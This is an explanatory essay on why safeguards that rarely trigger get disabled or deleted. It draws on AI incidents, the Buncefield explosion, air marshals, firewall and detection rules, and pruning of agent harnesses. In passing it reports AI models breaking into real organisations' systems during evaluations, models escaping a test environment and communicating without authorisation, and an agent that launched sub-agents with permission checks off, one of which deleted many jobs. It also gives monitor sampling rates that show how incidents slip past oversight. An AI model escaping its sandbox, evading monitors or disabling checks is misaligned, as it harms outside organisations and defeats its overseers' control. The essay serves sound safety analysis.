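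Anthropic argues that the gap is very unlikely to have increased the real danger, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to a commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the reasoning is that serious help with a weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. That is plausible for most contractors, but one person can have many short conversations. The commentary also says Anthropic wants to keep customers' data for 30 days because the steps of a weapons project can look harmless individually. A scan that judges each transcript separately could miss such a project.

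The gap is therefore modest evidence that filters on this traffic rarely have anything to catch, and much weaker evidence about Anthropic's customers.

### Test environments with an open door

Isolation, like a filter, can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company's models had to break into fictional computer systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had left some environments connected. In six runs, models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

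The earliest intrusion happened in April 2026. Anthropic began looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, and found all three incidents by the next day. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

The review covered 141,006 runs. Mowshowitz describes these as runs with open, unintended internet access, but Anthropic says only that its model could have obtained access during them. In a September letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that the company had not fully explained which tests the number covered or confirmed that there were no other incidents. The office also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and who was responsible for reading them.

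### The switch at Buncefield

At the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, technicians could disable a safeguard by testing it. Tank 912, which held petrol, had a gauge that sent the fuel level to the control room and set off alarms as the tank filled. If the gauge failed, an independent switch near the top of the tank was supposed to sound another alarm and shut the valves on the incoming pipelines.

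The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the accident's causes, explains how the switch worked. The tank had a lid that floated on the fuel. If the fuel reached a dangerous level, the lid would lift a hanging weight, raising a magnet and activating the switch. To test the switch without filling the tank, a technician raised a lever that had the same effect, then returned it to horizontal.

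The lever also had a lower position, because the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had designed the switch so that it could detect low fuel levels as well. On a tank that needed protection from overfilling, lowering the lever disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to keep the lever horizontal, but TAV did not make its purpose clear to the installer, Motherwell Control Systems. Motherwell's staff apparently thought it was meant to prevent tampering, and they fitted the switch in July 2004 without the padlock. After a test, someone could leave the lever in the lower position, or it could fall there by itself. A technician could therefore record a successful test and leave the tank unprotected.

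The gauge was also unreliable, sticking 14 times between the end of August 2005 and the accident. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called Motherwell. Nobody entered these failures in the electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened. The failures made the depot more dependent on the switch, which did not work.

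At 3:05 a.m. on December 11, 2005, the gauge stuck again while petrol was flowing into the tank. Its alarms did not sound because the displayed level never reached their thresholds. The switch did not work either, and petrol began to overflow at 5:37. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded, soon after 6:00. The explosion and fire injured more than 40 people. The fire engulfed over 20 tanks and burned for five days.

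The depot had other safeguards that existed only on paper or on a screen. The control-room display had a red emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected, and several supervisors did not know this. Auditors had checked whether the depot had safety systems, but not whether anyone used them or whether they worked.

TAV later added a pin that stopped the lever from going below horizontal. This was a better remedy than reminding technicians about the padlock, because it removed the dangerous position. Software owners can sometimes do the same. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. If a safeguard needs an off setting for legitimate work, its owner has to find out quickly when someone uses that setting in the wrong place.

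### Finding out sooner

A safeguard can send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to show that it is running. The backup-deletion check could send a message every minute, and a separate program could alert an engineer if the messages stopped. But a heartbeat may continue after the safeguard has stopped doing its job. Buncefield's gauge kept displaying a level after it stuck, and a heartbeat from Anthropic's classifiers could have looked normal as long as they were running on customers' traffic.

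A better signal would be a count of the commands the check inspected on each route in the past hour, which another program could compare with the number the agents issued. Later versions of Buncefield's gauge system could make a similar comparison and sound an alarm if the measured fuel level did not match the amount coming in.

False alarms also help show that a busy filter is still running. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless exchange in a million, it should raise about 133 false alarms over 133 million exchanges, and the chance of none is practically zero. Counting flags on each platform would therefore have given Anthropic strong evidence that something was wrong. The company's backup-deletion check has never raised a false alarm, so it needs an artificial signal.

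Harmless test inputs can show whether a safeguard is switched on, if the owner sends them through every route that real commands can take. The contractors' platforms carried roughly 400,000 exchanges a day, so one daily test message from an ordinary contractor account could have exposed the gap after about that many exchanges instead of 133 million. The red-teamers were already sending requests that working filters should have blocked, although some of their exercises may have been meant to run without filters.

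Test messages must use the same accounts and settings as real traffic, since a special marker could cause the system to handle them differently. After each test, the owner must also confirm that the safeguard is back in its normal state, which Buncefield's technicians did not know how to do. To test an isolated environment, a script can try to reach an outside address and cancel the run if it connects. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision and without internet access.

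To test every route, the owner needs a list of them. The hypothetical company's list might look like this, with invented figures that add up to its ten million commands a year.

| Route to the backups | Commands a year | Covered by the check? | Last successful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' command line | 9.7 million | Yes | Last night |
| Maintenance scripts | 200,000 | Exempt, with no end date | 14 months ago |
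| Storage provider's programming interface | 100,000 | No | Never |

The check covers 97% of commands, but that figure is misleading if most of the dangerous ones are in the last two rows. PocketOS lost its data through an API that its hosting company's safeguard did not cover. The exemption needs an owner, a reason and an end date, or it may outlast the work that required it.

The company should compile this list from network records, bills and account permissions. A list taken from the check's own settings would omit any route that nobody had connected to the check. Buncefield had a list of safety-critical parts, but the people who wrote it had no sound basis for choosing the parts, and the list was too inaccurate to guide maintenance.

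The inventory should also record how closely the owner watches each route. According to the commentary on the Risk Report, one of Anthropic's monitors reads 25% of the potentially consequential actions from common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misaligned behaviour all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If the monitor samples requests independently at that rate, there is only an 18% chance that it reads any of the requests in a 100-request incident. Light sampling may be sensible for low-risk traffic, but someone has to decide that the traffic is low-risk.

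Finally, the classifiers should keep logging even when blocking is turned off. Some work, such as testing what a model is capable of, requires an unblocked model. If the classifiers had kept recording what they would have blocked, Anthropic could have found the gap much earlier. It would also have had eleven months of direct evidence on how often contractors made dangerous requests, instead of reconstructing it from transcripts.

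The Risk Report describes another incident, for which Anthropic had no such record. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out through the deletion. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

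These signals help only if someone acts on them. Buncefield's supervisors knew the gauge kept sticking, and one asked for a backup switch. According to the letter from Casar's office, OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its teams saw its models communicating without authorisation in late May but did not escalate the matter. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. Each alert therefore needs a named person to investigate it and a rule for what happens if that person does nothing.

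The effort put into checking that a safeguard still works should depend on what an unnoticed failure would cost. The engineers estimate that the backup-deletion check prevents $98 million of expected losses a year, so an eleven-month gap would cost an expected $90 million. The gap would also weaken the manager's evidence, because the check would have been working for only 13 months of the two years, which raises the upper limit on catches from 1.5 to 2.8 a year. A nightly test on every route is cheap by comparison. For the second signature on refunds, an occasional look at the records is enough, because a missed bad refund costs only $10,000.

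## Can a safeguard do its work without triggering?

A safeguard can prevent losses without ever triggering, because people who know about it may decide not to attempt an attack. Because of this deterrence, a safeguard can trigger less often as its value rises. Suppose attackers would make ten attempts a year without a safeguard, and that the safeguard stops 80% of the attempts made when it is in place.

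| Share of attempts deterred | Attempts made | Stopped | Successful | Prevented in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Half | 5 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The safeguard is worth most in the last row, where its log is empty. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the number of attempts the safeguard stopped, not on the number it deterred. The owner should also correct the break-even rule by adding to the catch rate the deterred attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

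Deterrence depends on what an attacker stands to lose. If success is worth G to the attacker, failure costs F, and the attacker expects to fail with probability q, an attempt is worthwhile only if

(1 − q) × G > q × F

A hijacker who fails may die or go to prison, but someone who asks a chatbot for forbidden help and is refused may lose only a few seconds. Even a filter that stops 99% of such requests may therefore deter few people unless the company also closes their accounts or reports them.

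An inner safeguard can also trigger less often because an outer one stops attempts before they reach it. Unlike deterrence, this makes the inner safeguard less valuable, and importance measures for nuclear plants reflect that.

Users may also learn what a safeguard blocks. If an engineer's clean-up script sets off the backup-deletion check at the hypothetical company, the engineer will probably write the next one differently. If that prevents an accident, the check deserves some credit. But the engineer may instead give up on useful work, a loss that never appears as a false alarm, or switch to an interface that the check does not cover, and the log looks the same in all three cases.

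### The price of an arrest

The US Federal Air Marshal Service puts armed, undercover officers on some passenger flights. It had 33 marshals before the September 11 attacks in 2001 and grew to several thousand afterwards. In a speech in the Congressional Record (2009), Representative John Duncan of Tennessee called it probably the most "needless, useless agency" in the federal government. Congress was about to give it $860 million, and its marshals had made an average of 4.2 arrests a year since 2001, or roughly $200 million per arrest. He repeated the argument in *Duncan Commends Air Marshal Funding Cut* (2012), where he welcomed a cut of $86.5 million.

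The marshals' defenders replied that arrests were the wrong measure. Clinton's *Tenn. Congressman Wants To Eliminate Air Marshals* (2012) quotes the president of a federal officers' association as saying, "The low number of arrests is actually to their credit." The Police Magazine opinion piece *Fly the Deadly Skies* (2015) called Duncan's approach faulty and said the marshals should get "every available dollar".

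Duncan's figure is a poor measure of a service meant to prevent hijackings, but contrary to the reply, it isn't proof of success either, because marshals would also make few arrests on planes that nobody wanted to hijack. None of the several dozen arrests they had made was related to terrorism, so they had caught no hijackers.

The Air Marshal Association (2024), which represents marshals, used an argument like Duncan's in testimony to Congress. It criticised Quiet Skies, a programme that sends marshals on missions chosen by rules like those border agencies use, saying that to its knowledge no such mission had ever identified a terrorist or stopped an attack. The lack of such results is a fairer test of Quiet Skies than of ordinary patrols if the people under observation don't know about it, since a secret mission cannot deter them.

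In 2017 GAO looked for evidence that air marshals deter attacks and found almost none. Officials told the auditors that deterrence was one of the marshals' main contributions, but the TSA, which runs the service, had no data on whether the marshals or any of its other safeguards deterred attacks. Officials pointed out that nobody had hijacked an American airliner since 2002, but they had no specific evidence that marshals were the reason.

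That record has other possible explanations. Airlines had to install hardened cockpit doors by April 2003, and passengers who know what happened in 2001 are more likely to fight back. In the years just before 2001, hijackings inside the United States killed nobody, even though there were hardly any marshals. And even if attacks like September 11 would have happened once a decade on average without any new security, there would have been a 22% chance of going 15 years without one.

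### Marshals and cockpit doors

An engineer and a political scientist, Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008), compared marshals with cockpit doors by calculating what each costs per life saved:

cost per life saved = annual cost / (share of risk removed × deaths a year without new security)

They assumed that an attack on the scale of September 11 would otherwise happen once every ten years, killing an average of 300 people a year. They judged that checks before boarding would remove half of this risk. They divided the other half equally among crew and passenger resistance, hardened doors, and marshals, or 16.67% each. But they assumed that marshals would be on only 10% of the flights that terrorists chose, so they reduced the marshals' share to 1.67%.

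| | Hardened doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Share of risk removed | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Lives saved a year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |
| The same, if checks before boarding remove 80% of the risk | $2 million | $450 million |

The marshals' $900 million includes about $195 million in revenue that airlines lose by giving them free seats. US agencies typically accept costs of $1 million to $10 million per life saved, so the doors easily meet that standard and the marshals don't. The last row shows that an outer layer of stronger checks before boarding leaves less for either safeguard to do, which makes both look two and a half times as expensive per life saved.

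The equal shares are assumed, but the gap between doors and marshals is so wide that moderate errors would not close it. A more serious objection is that the calculation ties the marshals' benefit to the share of flights they cover. That is right for stopping a hijacking in progress, but a hijacker who does not know which flights have marshals may be deterred from hijacking any flight. At 10% coverage, plotters who planned to seize four planes would have a 34% chance of meeting a marshal on at least one. Stewart and Mueller accept that marshals probably deter some attacks, but think the low coverage weakens the effect.

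Their figures still put an upper limit on the value of deterrence. The other measures leave 16.67% of the original risk, or 50 deaths a year. If marshals deterred every remaining attack, they would cost $18 million per life saved, which is still too much by the usual standard.

That ceiling rises once the calculation includes economic damage. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, put the loss from one successful attack at $50 billion and the annual cost of the marshals at $1.2 billion. They estimated that the other existing layers would foil 93% of attempts and that marshals would raise this by about one percentage point. On those figures, the marshals break even only if terrorists would otherwise attack 2.4 times a year. A secondary barrier, which blocks access to the cockpit while the door is open, would cost $13.5 million a year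 for all American airliners and break even at one attack every 200 years.

If marshals instead deterred all of the remaining 7%, they would break even at one attempt about every three years. With a loss of $200 billion, the paper's upper estimate for all of September 11, one attempt every 12 years would be enough. Someone who believed in both complete deterrence and a loss that large could defend the programme. But complete deterrence is a strong claim, and Stewart and Mueller also tested a more moderate one. If better intelligence or stronger deterrence made marshals as effective as officers on a quarter of the targeted flights, they would add 1.7 percentage points. At a $50 billion loss, they would still need about 1.4 attacks a year to break even.

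A later book by the pair is even less favourable, putting the reduction in risk at only 0.2%, according to Ohio State University's Mershon Center.

Congress could also keep some of the deterrence for less money. Stewart and Mueller proposed cutting the marshals' budget by 75%, doubling the budget for armed pilots and installing secondary barriers. In their model, keeping the marshals' full budget would cost another $900 million a year and reduce risk by another 0.1 percentage points. The model does not measure how the cut would affect deterrence, but a TSA official told GAO that adding marshals may at some point bring diminishing returns. Hijackers who cannot tell which flights have marshals might not notice the cut unless it becomes public.

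### What would count as evidence

In Connecticut Public's *Should We End The Controversial Air Marshal Program?* (2015), the host asked Duncan whether the deterrent effect of marshals might be worth a billion dollars a year. "You could justify almost anything on that basis," he replied. He is right that a supporter can always credit an absence of attacks to deterrence. But a safeguard cannot deter more loss than would occur without it, so deterrence cannot justify unlimited spending. If deterrence works, attackers should also behave differently when they believe the safeguard is absent, and in principle someone can check whether they do.

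The most direct way to test whether a safeguard deters attempts is to withdraw it at randomly chosen sites and compare the number of attempts. Would-be attackers have to know about the withdrawal, though. If the TSA secretly took marshals off half of all flights, hijackers would have no reason to change their plans, and the experiment would measure only the hijackings that marshals stop. Announcing the withdrawal would test deterrence but put passengers at risk. It would also take too long, because by the rule of three the TSA would need 30 years without an attempt to show that the rate was below one a decade. The method is better suited to frequent, minor offences such as fare-dodging, where a few weeks might be enough.

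Comparing places with and without a safeguard avoids having to withdraw it, but owners tend to put safeguards where they expect trouble. American marshals often fly on routes that intelligence suggests are risky, so a simple comparison could make marshals seem to attract hijackers. Random assignment would remove that bias. Stewart and Mueller cite an Australian newspaper report that the country's marshals had begun to fly random assignments, except when protecting important passengers. But hijackings are too rare for the comparison to show much, and it has the same problem as a secret withdrawal if attackers can't tell which flights have marshals.

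Attackers may also move to another target, which criminologists call displacement. If attacks fall at guarded airports and rise at unguarded ones, the guards are probably deterring someone, but society gains only the difference between the harm prevented and the harm done elsewhere. Stewart and Mueller cite an estimate that shooting down an airliner with a shoulder-fired missile would cost more than $15 billion. If air marshals led a group to do that instead of a $50 billion hijacking, they would save at most $35 billion.

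Finally, would-be attackers sometimes say what deters them. TSA officials told GAO about a 2014 article in an al-Qaeda online magazine that encouraged readers to avoid airports with a certain safeguard, which GAO does not name. The article is better evidence than an absence of hijackings because it shows that an enemy noticed the safeguard and changed its advice. It is also evidence of displacement, since readers could choose other airports. It does not show how many readers would have attacked.

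Researchers at a government-funded centre suggested to the auditors, as a substitute, letting covert testers choose their own method of attack and seeing which safeguards they avoid. But testers do not risk death or prison, so they may be bolder than real attackers.

GAO records that the TSA followed up from 2018 to 2021 by studying "threat shifting", meaning how adversaries respond to the safeguards they perceive, and that this work included marshals. The studies examined how changing a safeguard's visibility, frequency or predictability might push attackers towards choices that suit the defenders. GAO closed its recommendation because the TSA had pursued ways to assess deterrence, but GAO's published account gives no estimate of how many attacks marshals deter. The service continued, with funding of $735 million in 2023 and a request for $843 million for 2025 (Sherman 2024, *Federal Air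 Marshal Service*).

### Hidden and visible safeguards

A safeguard can deter people only if they know it exists, but its owner can still hide where it is. *Congress Shouldn’t Ground Air Marshals Amid Current Threats, Their Boss Says* (Wegmann, 2015) quotes the air marshals' director as saying "We want our adversaries to know" that marshals are on board. The marshals, however, travel in plain clothes.

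Anthropic took a somewhat similar approach in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. The model's 319-page safety document disclosed a safeguard against requests for help with developing advanced AI, but users would not learn when it had acted on their own requests. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users when their…* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the safeguard passed some of these requests to a less capable model. AI researchers objected, and within days Anthropic apologised and agreed to tell users each time a request went to the older Opus 4.8 model and to give software developers a reason.

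Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding a safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false alarms. The company now says that hiding the safeguard for these reasons was the wrong trade-off.

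A determined user learns from each visible refusal which wording failed, and can keep rewording the request until something passes. To counter this, the owner may have to block a wider range of requests similar to the dangerous ones, including more harmless ones.

But hiding a safeguard harms innocent users more on a chatbot than on a plane. Passengers lose nothing by sitting near an undercover marshal, but a researcher who unknowingly receives worse answers may waste days on them. Users also cannot report a false alarm they never see, so outsiders would have struggled to check Anthropic's claim that there were very few. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this kind of restriction entirely.

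When users don't know that a safeguard is acting, its triggers show fairly directly what they are asking for. Once they know, the count may fall because the safeguard deters them, they have learned to rephrase their requests, or they have moved to another company's model. To tell which of these happened, Anthropic would need to look at what the same users did next.

All of this concerns people who misuse a model. Whether knowing about a safeguard changes the model's own behavior is less settled. People avoid guarded targets because they fear death, prison or wasted effort, and it isn't clear that an AI agent has anything comparable to lose. The hypothetical company could study its agents more easily than the TSA can study hijackers, by running the same tasks many times on a copy of its systems, mentioning the backup-deletion check in a random half of the runs, and comparing how often the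 agents start on a deletion. If they did so less often when told about the check, someone would still have to read the transcripts to see whether the agents had given up on the deletion or looked for a route that the check does not cover.

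## Why do organisations delete controls that are not used?

Security teams routinely close accounts that nobody signs in to and uninstall software that nobody runs, which usually makes their systems safer. This routine goes wrong when the unused item is a safeguard, because usage reports list it like any other unused item.

### Cleaning up a firewall

A firewall checks network traffic against a list of rules, in order, and applies the first one that matches. An allow rule lets the traffic through, and a deny rule blocks it. A counter records each rule's hits, the number of times traffic has matched it. Over the years, staff add rules for projects that later end and programs that the business replaces, so an old firewall often has many rules with no hits.

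Palo Alto Networks' *Remove Unused Rules* tells administrators to list the firewall rules with a hit count of zero, find out whether the business still needs them, and disable or delete the rest. Its example is a rule allowing a file-transfer program that the business no longer uses. Keeping such a rule may give an attacker a way in. Palo Alto Networks considers disabling a rule safer than deleting it, because some traffic appears only once a quarter or once a year.

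Much of the other advice is about how long to wait before deleting a rule. Tenable's *3.1 Ensure that unused policies are reviewed regularly* suggests two reviews a year and warns that rules meant for a business emergency may show no hits if reviews are too frequent. AlgoSec's *Unused and low-use firewall rules* (2026) says no single waiting period suits every rule, since a disaster-recovery connection might carry traffic only twice a year and an upgrade might have reset the counter. When jroy777 (2023) asked on a Cisco forum whether it was safe to remove many rules with zero hits, one reply suggested first checking that the counters on busy rules were still rising.

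These precautions mostly protect against cutting off traffic that somebody needs. A guide on SolarWinds' user forum recommends disabling a rule with no hits, then removing it once the administrator is confident that nobody will complain about service availability. This test makes sense for allow rules, because people complain when their work stops. But it could also lead the administrator to remove an essential deny rule, because users don't report that an attacker's traffic is now getting through.

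### Permissions and prohibitions

Suppose the hypothetical company's usage report shows no uses in two years for either the agents' permission to delete backups or the check that stops them from doing so. The two entries look the same, even though deleting the permission would make the disaster less likely and deleting the check would make it more likely.

| | Unused permission | Unused prohibition |
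|---|---|---|
| Example | Agents may delete backups | A check blocks the deletion of backups |
| Direct effect of deleting it | Fewer dangerous actions are possible | More dangerous actions are possible |
| First sign of a mistake | Someone cannot do their work | Often the loss itself |
| Usual cost of a mistake | A delay until someone restores it | The loss that the prohibition would have prevented |

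If the agents never need to delete backups, the company should first remove their permission to do so. The check may then no longer be worth $4 million a year, as with any safeguard that has a reliable layer in front of it.

An administrator can often work out what deleting a deny rule would do without waiting for traffic to match it. Suppose one rule blocks contractors from the payroll server, and a later rule lets everyone on the internal network reach every server. Deleting the deny rule would let the contractors' traffic through, because it would match the later rule. If there were no such allow rule and the firewall blocked all unmatched traffic, deleting the deny rule would change nothing until someone added a broad allow rule.

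Some software already treats allow rules and deny rules differently. Google Cloud's *Firewall Insights categories and states* describes a tool that flags allow rules with no hits as possibly too permissive. The tool flags deny rules when they do have hits, so that administrators can check whether the firewall blocked an attack or legitimate traffic. It also compares rules to find any that others of equal or higher priority already cover. This comparison is better evidence than a hit count that a deny rule is redundant, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone has attacked yet.

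The distinction depends on a control's purpose, which its label may not show. Many organisations keep an emergency administrator account for when the usual administrators cannot sign in, for instance because the phone network that delivers their login codes is down. The account is technically a very powerful permission, but it is also a safeguard against being locked out. In a year without a lockout, nobody uses it except to test it.

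Rules about inactive accounts can easily lead organisations to disable emergency accounts. CSF Tools' *AC-2(3): Disable Accounts* reproduces a control from a US government security standard, which requires organisations to disable accounts after a period of inactivity that they choose. This is sensible, because an attacker could take over any forgotten account. TAMU-CC's *AC-2(3) Account Management*, a university's version of the control, sets the period at 180 days. An organisation that applied such a rule without exceptions would disable an unused emergency account within about six months, and might find out only during the emergency.

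The people who write these standards know about the problem, but their terms are easy to misread. STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Entra ID must use Privileged Identity Management (PIM)* (2025) uses "emergency accounts" to mean accounts created in response to a crisis, and warns that disabling them automatically could prevent maintenance during the crisis. The government standard, as STIG Viewer reproduces it, requires organisations to disable these accounts once they are no longer needed. It exempts "accounts of last resort" from automatic disabling, and these are closer to what most administrators mean by an emergency account.

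Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts for Entra ID, its service for managing sign-ins, and says their credentials must be exempt from automated clean-up for lack of use. It also recommends an alert whenever anyone signs in to one of these accounts, and a test at least every 90 days. The alert limits the harm a thief could do with the account, and the test shows whether the account would work in an emergency.

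### Detection rules that never trigger

Intrusion-detection systems are a good test of whether organisations delete safeguards for lack of use, because they contain thousands of rules and most never trigger. Each rule describes the signs of a known attack, and the system alerts an analyst when network traffic matches one.

*Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) studied about 130,000 rules at a company that monitors hundreds of customers' networks. NCC Group identifies the company as Fox-IT. The rules came from three commercial rule sets and one that the company had written itself. The study matched them with alerts and investigations from mid-2009 to mid-2018.

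| | Number | Different rules involved |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 62.3 million | 19,744 |
| Incidents that analysts investigated | 150,437 | 6,720 |
| Incidents that carried some risk | 13,589 | 2,618 |
| Successful attacks | 106 | 80 |

More than 110,000 rules, or 85%, never produced an alert. That share is uncertain because the records of the commercial rules begin only in 2018 or 2019, about when the alert logs end. Rules the vendors added later could not have appeared in the logs. But the records also omit rules the vendors had deleted earlier, many of which may never have triggered either.

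Just 672 rules produced 80% of the alerts, and analysts investigated alerts from only 89 of them. A team that judged rules by how often they triggered would therefore keep many that are mostly noise, and might delete others shortly before they mattered. Vermeer and colleagues examined 50 of the 672 busiest rules and found that 28% had been quiet until a single event triggered them, in some cases thousands of times in a day.

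However, the company did not delete rules for producing few or no alerts. One analyst told the researchers that "we tend to only delete rules if they're actually, like, flooding." Another said it was better to leave an old rule on because attackers might return to an old version of a tool. The commercial vendors occasionally purged rules, but many of those they removed listed servers and security certificates that attackers had stopped using. Among the company's own rules, those that had caused at least one false alarm serious enough to investigate received about twice as many updates as those whose investigations had all been justified.

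Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023), in *Alert Alchemy*, interviewed 17 people who write or manage such rules at nine organisations. All 17 judged a rule partly by how many alerts it produced, and 16 mentioned false alarms. Only three named missed attacks as a main concern, and one of them worked in incident response and would have to deal with any attack that was missed. The sample is small, and seven of the 17 worked for the same company, but the result makes sense because analysts see every false alarm, while almost nobody tells them about the attacks they missed.

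Some interviewees even treated a lack of triggers as a sign of quality. They ran a new rule on the traffic of several large customers, and if it did not trigger, they concluded that it was specific enough not to flood the analysts with alerts. This is reasonable evidence about false alarms, but a rule that could never match an attack because of a typo would also pass, so the team would need a planted test attack to tell the two apart.

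Seven of the organisations tailored their rules to particular networks, and five of these removed a rule once the network no longer needed it, for example because every copy of the vulnerable software had been updated. This is a good reason to remove a rule, because the attack can no longer succeed there. The other organisations kept old rules if the threat was severe enough. The researchers suggest that reviewing rules individually is easier with a small set, while an organisation with tens of thousands may find it less work to keep them all.

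Research on detection rules can also overlook the ones that never trigger. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) compares rules that helped a commercial security centre detect incidents with rules that mainly produced noise. A rule that had never triggered would belong to neither group, although it might be the only protection against a rare attack.

Lack of use alone therefore doesn't lead to deletion. An idle detection rule uses some computing power but none of the analysts' time, so most teams have little reason to remove it. The backup-deletion check is more likely to be deleted because somebody has to approve its $4 million bill every year.

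### Stripping down agent software

Developers of AI agents also tend to delete unused controls. They call the software around a language model its harness, which includes the agent's instructions, its tools and the checks on its commands. They usually add to the harness when the agent makes a mistake, and some of it becomes unnecessary when a better model arrives.

In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani (2026) writes, "You only add constraints when you've seen a real failure." Osmani says developers should be able to trace every line of an agent's standing instructions to something that went wrong, and should remove constraints once a more capable model makes them redundant. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) similarly advises improving the controls when a problem has occurred several times.

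There are good reasons for this advice. The model reads its standing instructions at every step, and Osmani argues that each additional rule makes the others matter less. He mentions a company that keeps its instructions under 60 lines. Developers can also imagine far more mistakes than an agent will make. If they can think of 200 small mistakes that would each cost $20 to correct, waiting for each to happen once before adding a rule would cost at most $4,000. Writing all 200 rules in advance would probably cost more and make the agent worse.

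In *The Scaffolding Audit*, Pan makes the case for removing old parts of a model's scaffolding. Some only waste time, such as a program that repairs badly formatted output from a model that can no longer produce any. Others make a new model worse. An instruction to reason step by step may have helped an older model but can lead a newer one to overthink a simple task. The most harmful parts limit what the new model can do, for instance by splitting a job into six pieces because the older model lost track of longer jobs. Pan also points out that nothing breaks when a workaround becomes unnecessary, so developers rarely notice and the workarounds accumulate.

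For most workarounds, a lack of use is good evidence that they are no longer needed. Suppose a program repairs badly formatted output from a model. The old model produced such output once in 100 responses, and the new one has produced 10,000 responses without needing a repair. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the new rate is 3 in 10,000, and each failure would only require another attempt. The developers can delete the repair program and restore it if they are wrong.

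The advice fails for a disaster that has not happened yet. By the break-even rule, waiting for the first failure makes sense only if that failure would cost less than the protection up to that point. If the check would stop one deletion every 100 years, as the engineers estimate, the company would spend an average of $400 million on it before it first stopped one, compared with the $10 billion it would lose if that deletion went ahead.

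Testing a new model without the check would not show whether the check is needed either, because a model that attempted no deletions in 1,000 test tasks could still attempt up to 3,000 in a year of a million tasks. Pan suggests labelling each workaround with the weakness it compensates for and the model that showed it. A safeguard against something no model has yet done at the company could not be labelled this way, so anyone removing unlabelled parts might delete it.

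Osmani's advice leaves some room for such safeguards. He accepts rules that come from a "hard external constraint" as well as those that come from a past failure, and he recommends scripts that block destructive commands, such as those that delete database tables. A company also need not wait for its own failure, because it can trace a check to the incidents in which PocketOS and Alexey Grigorev lost live data and backups to coding agents.

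The argument that unused rules take up the model's attention applies mainly to written instructions. A script that intercepts a command takes up no space in the instructions and does not interrupt the agent until it blocks something. A developer who wants a short instruction file can therefore move a rare but important prohibition into a script instead of deleting it. The agent is also less able to ignore a script than a written instruction.

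### Learning from a short record

Bad advice and confusing reports only partly explain why people give up protection they have not needed. Psychologists have found that people treat a rare danger differently when they learn about it from their own experience rather than from a description.

In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked students to choose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Among students who read these odds, 64% accepted the certain loss. Other students had to discover the odds by pressing two buttons that showed sample outcomes. They could press as often as they liked before making one real choice, and only 28% of them accepted the certain loss.

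Rare gains also had less influence on the students who learned from experience. Among those who read the odds, 48% chose a 10% chance of winning 32 points over a certain gain of 3, compared with 20% of those who sampled.

Small samples explain much of the difference. The students typically pressed each button seven or eight times, or about 15 presses in total. If each press has a 10% chance of producing the large loss, the chance of never seeing it in seven presses is 48%. Fox and Hadar (2006) reanalysed the experiment and argued that people were responding fairly normally to the outcomes they had seen.

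The experiment shows a tendency, but the students did not necessarily make a mistake. The gamble lost 3.2 points on average, barely more than the certain loss of 3, so either choice was defensible. A student who had never seen the large loss also had no way of knowing about it. The manager does know about the $10 billion loss, so relying only on two years of experience would be harder to excuse.

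Homeowners who pay for flood insurance similarly tend to drop it within a few years. *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program* (Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther, 2012) analysed the programme's entire portfolio from 2001 to 2009 and found that the median new policy lasted between two and four years. Of the policies taken out in 2001, 73% were still in force after one year, 49% after two and 20% after eight. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once in 30 years, but a 97% chance of staying dry for three. Three dry years are therefore almost no evidence that its owner can do without insurance.

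Some owners had good reasons to stop paying, such as moving house or finding that the premium cost more than the protection was worth to them. Moving cannot explain all of the lapses, because Americans typically stayed in their homes for longer than they kept these policies. Disappointment with a lack of floods cannot explain them all either, because people who had made large claims dropped their insurance sooner than others, although people who had made small claims kept it longer. The study shows that households often give up protection quickly, but it does not show how many were wrong to do so.

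### Successes that were partly luck

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that near misses can make people less cautious. In one experiment, participants decided whether a Mars rover should keep driving despite a likely sandstorm. They learned that driving in a severe storm carried a 40% chance of catastrophic wheel damage. Those who also learned that the rover had already survived such conditions were much more willing to drive.

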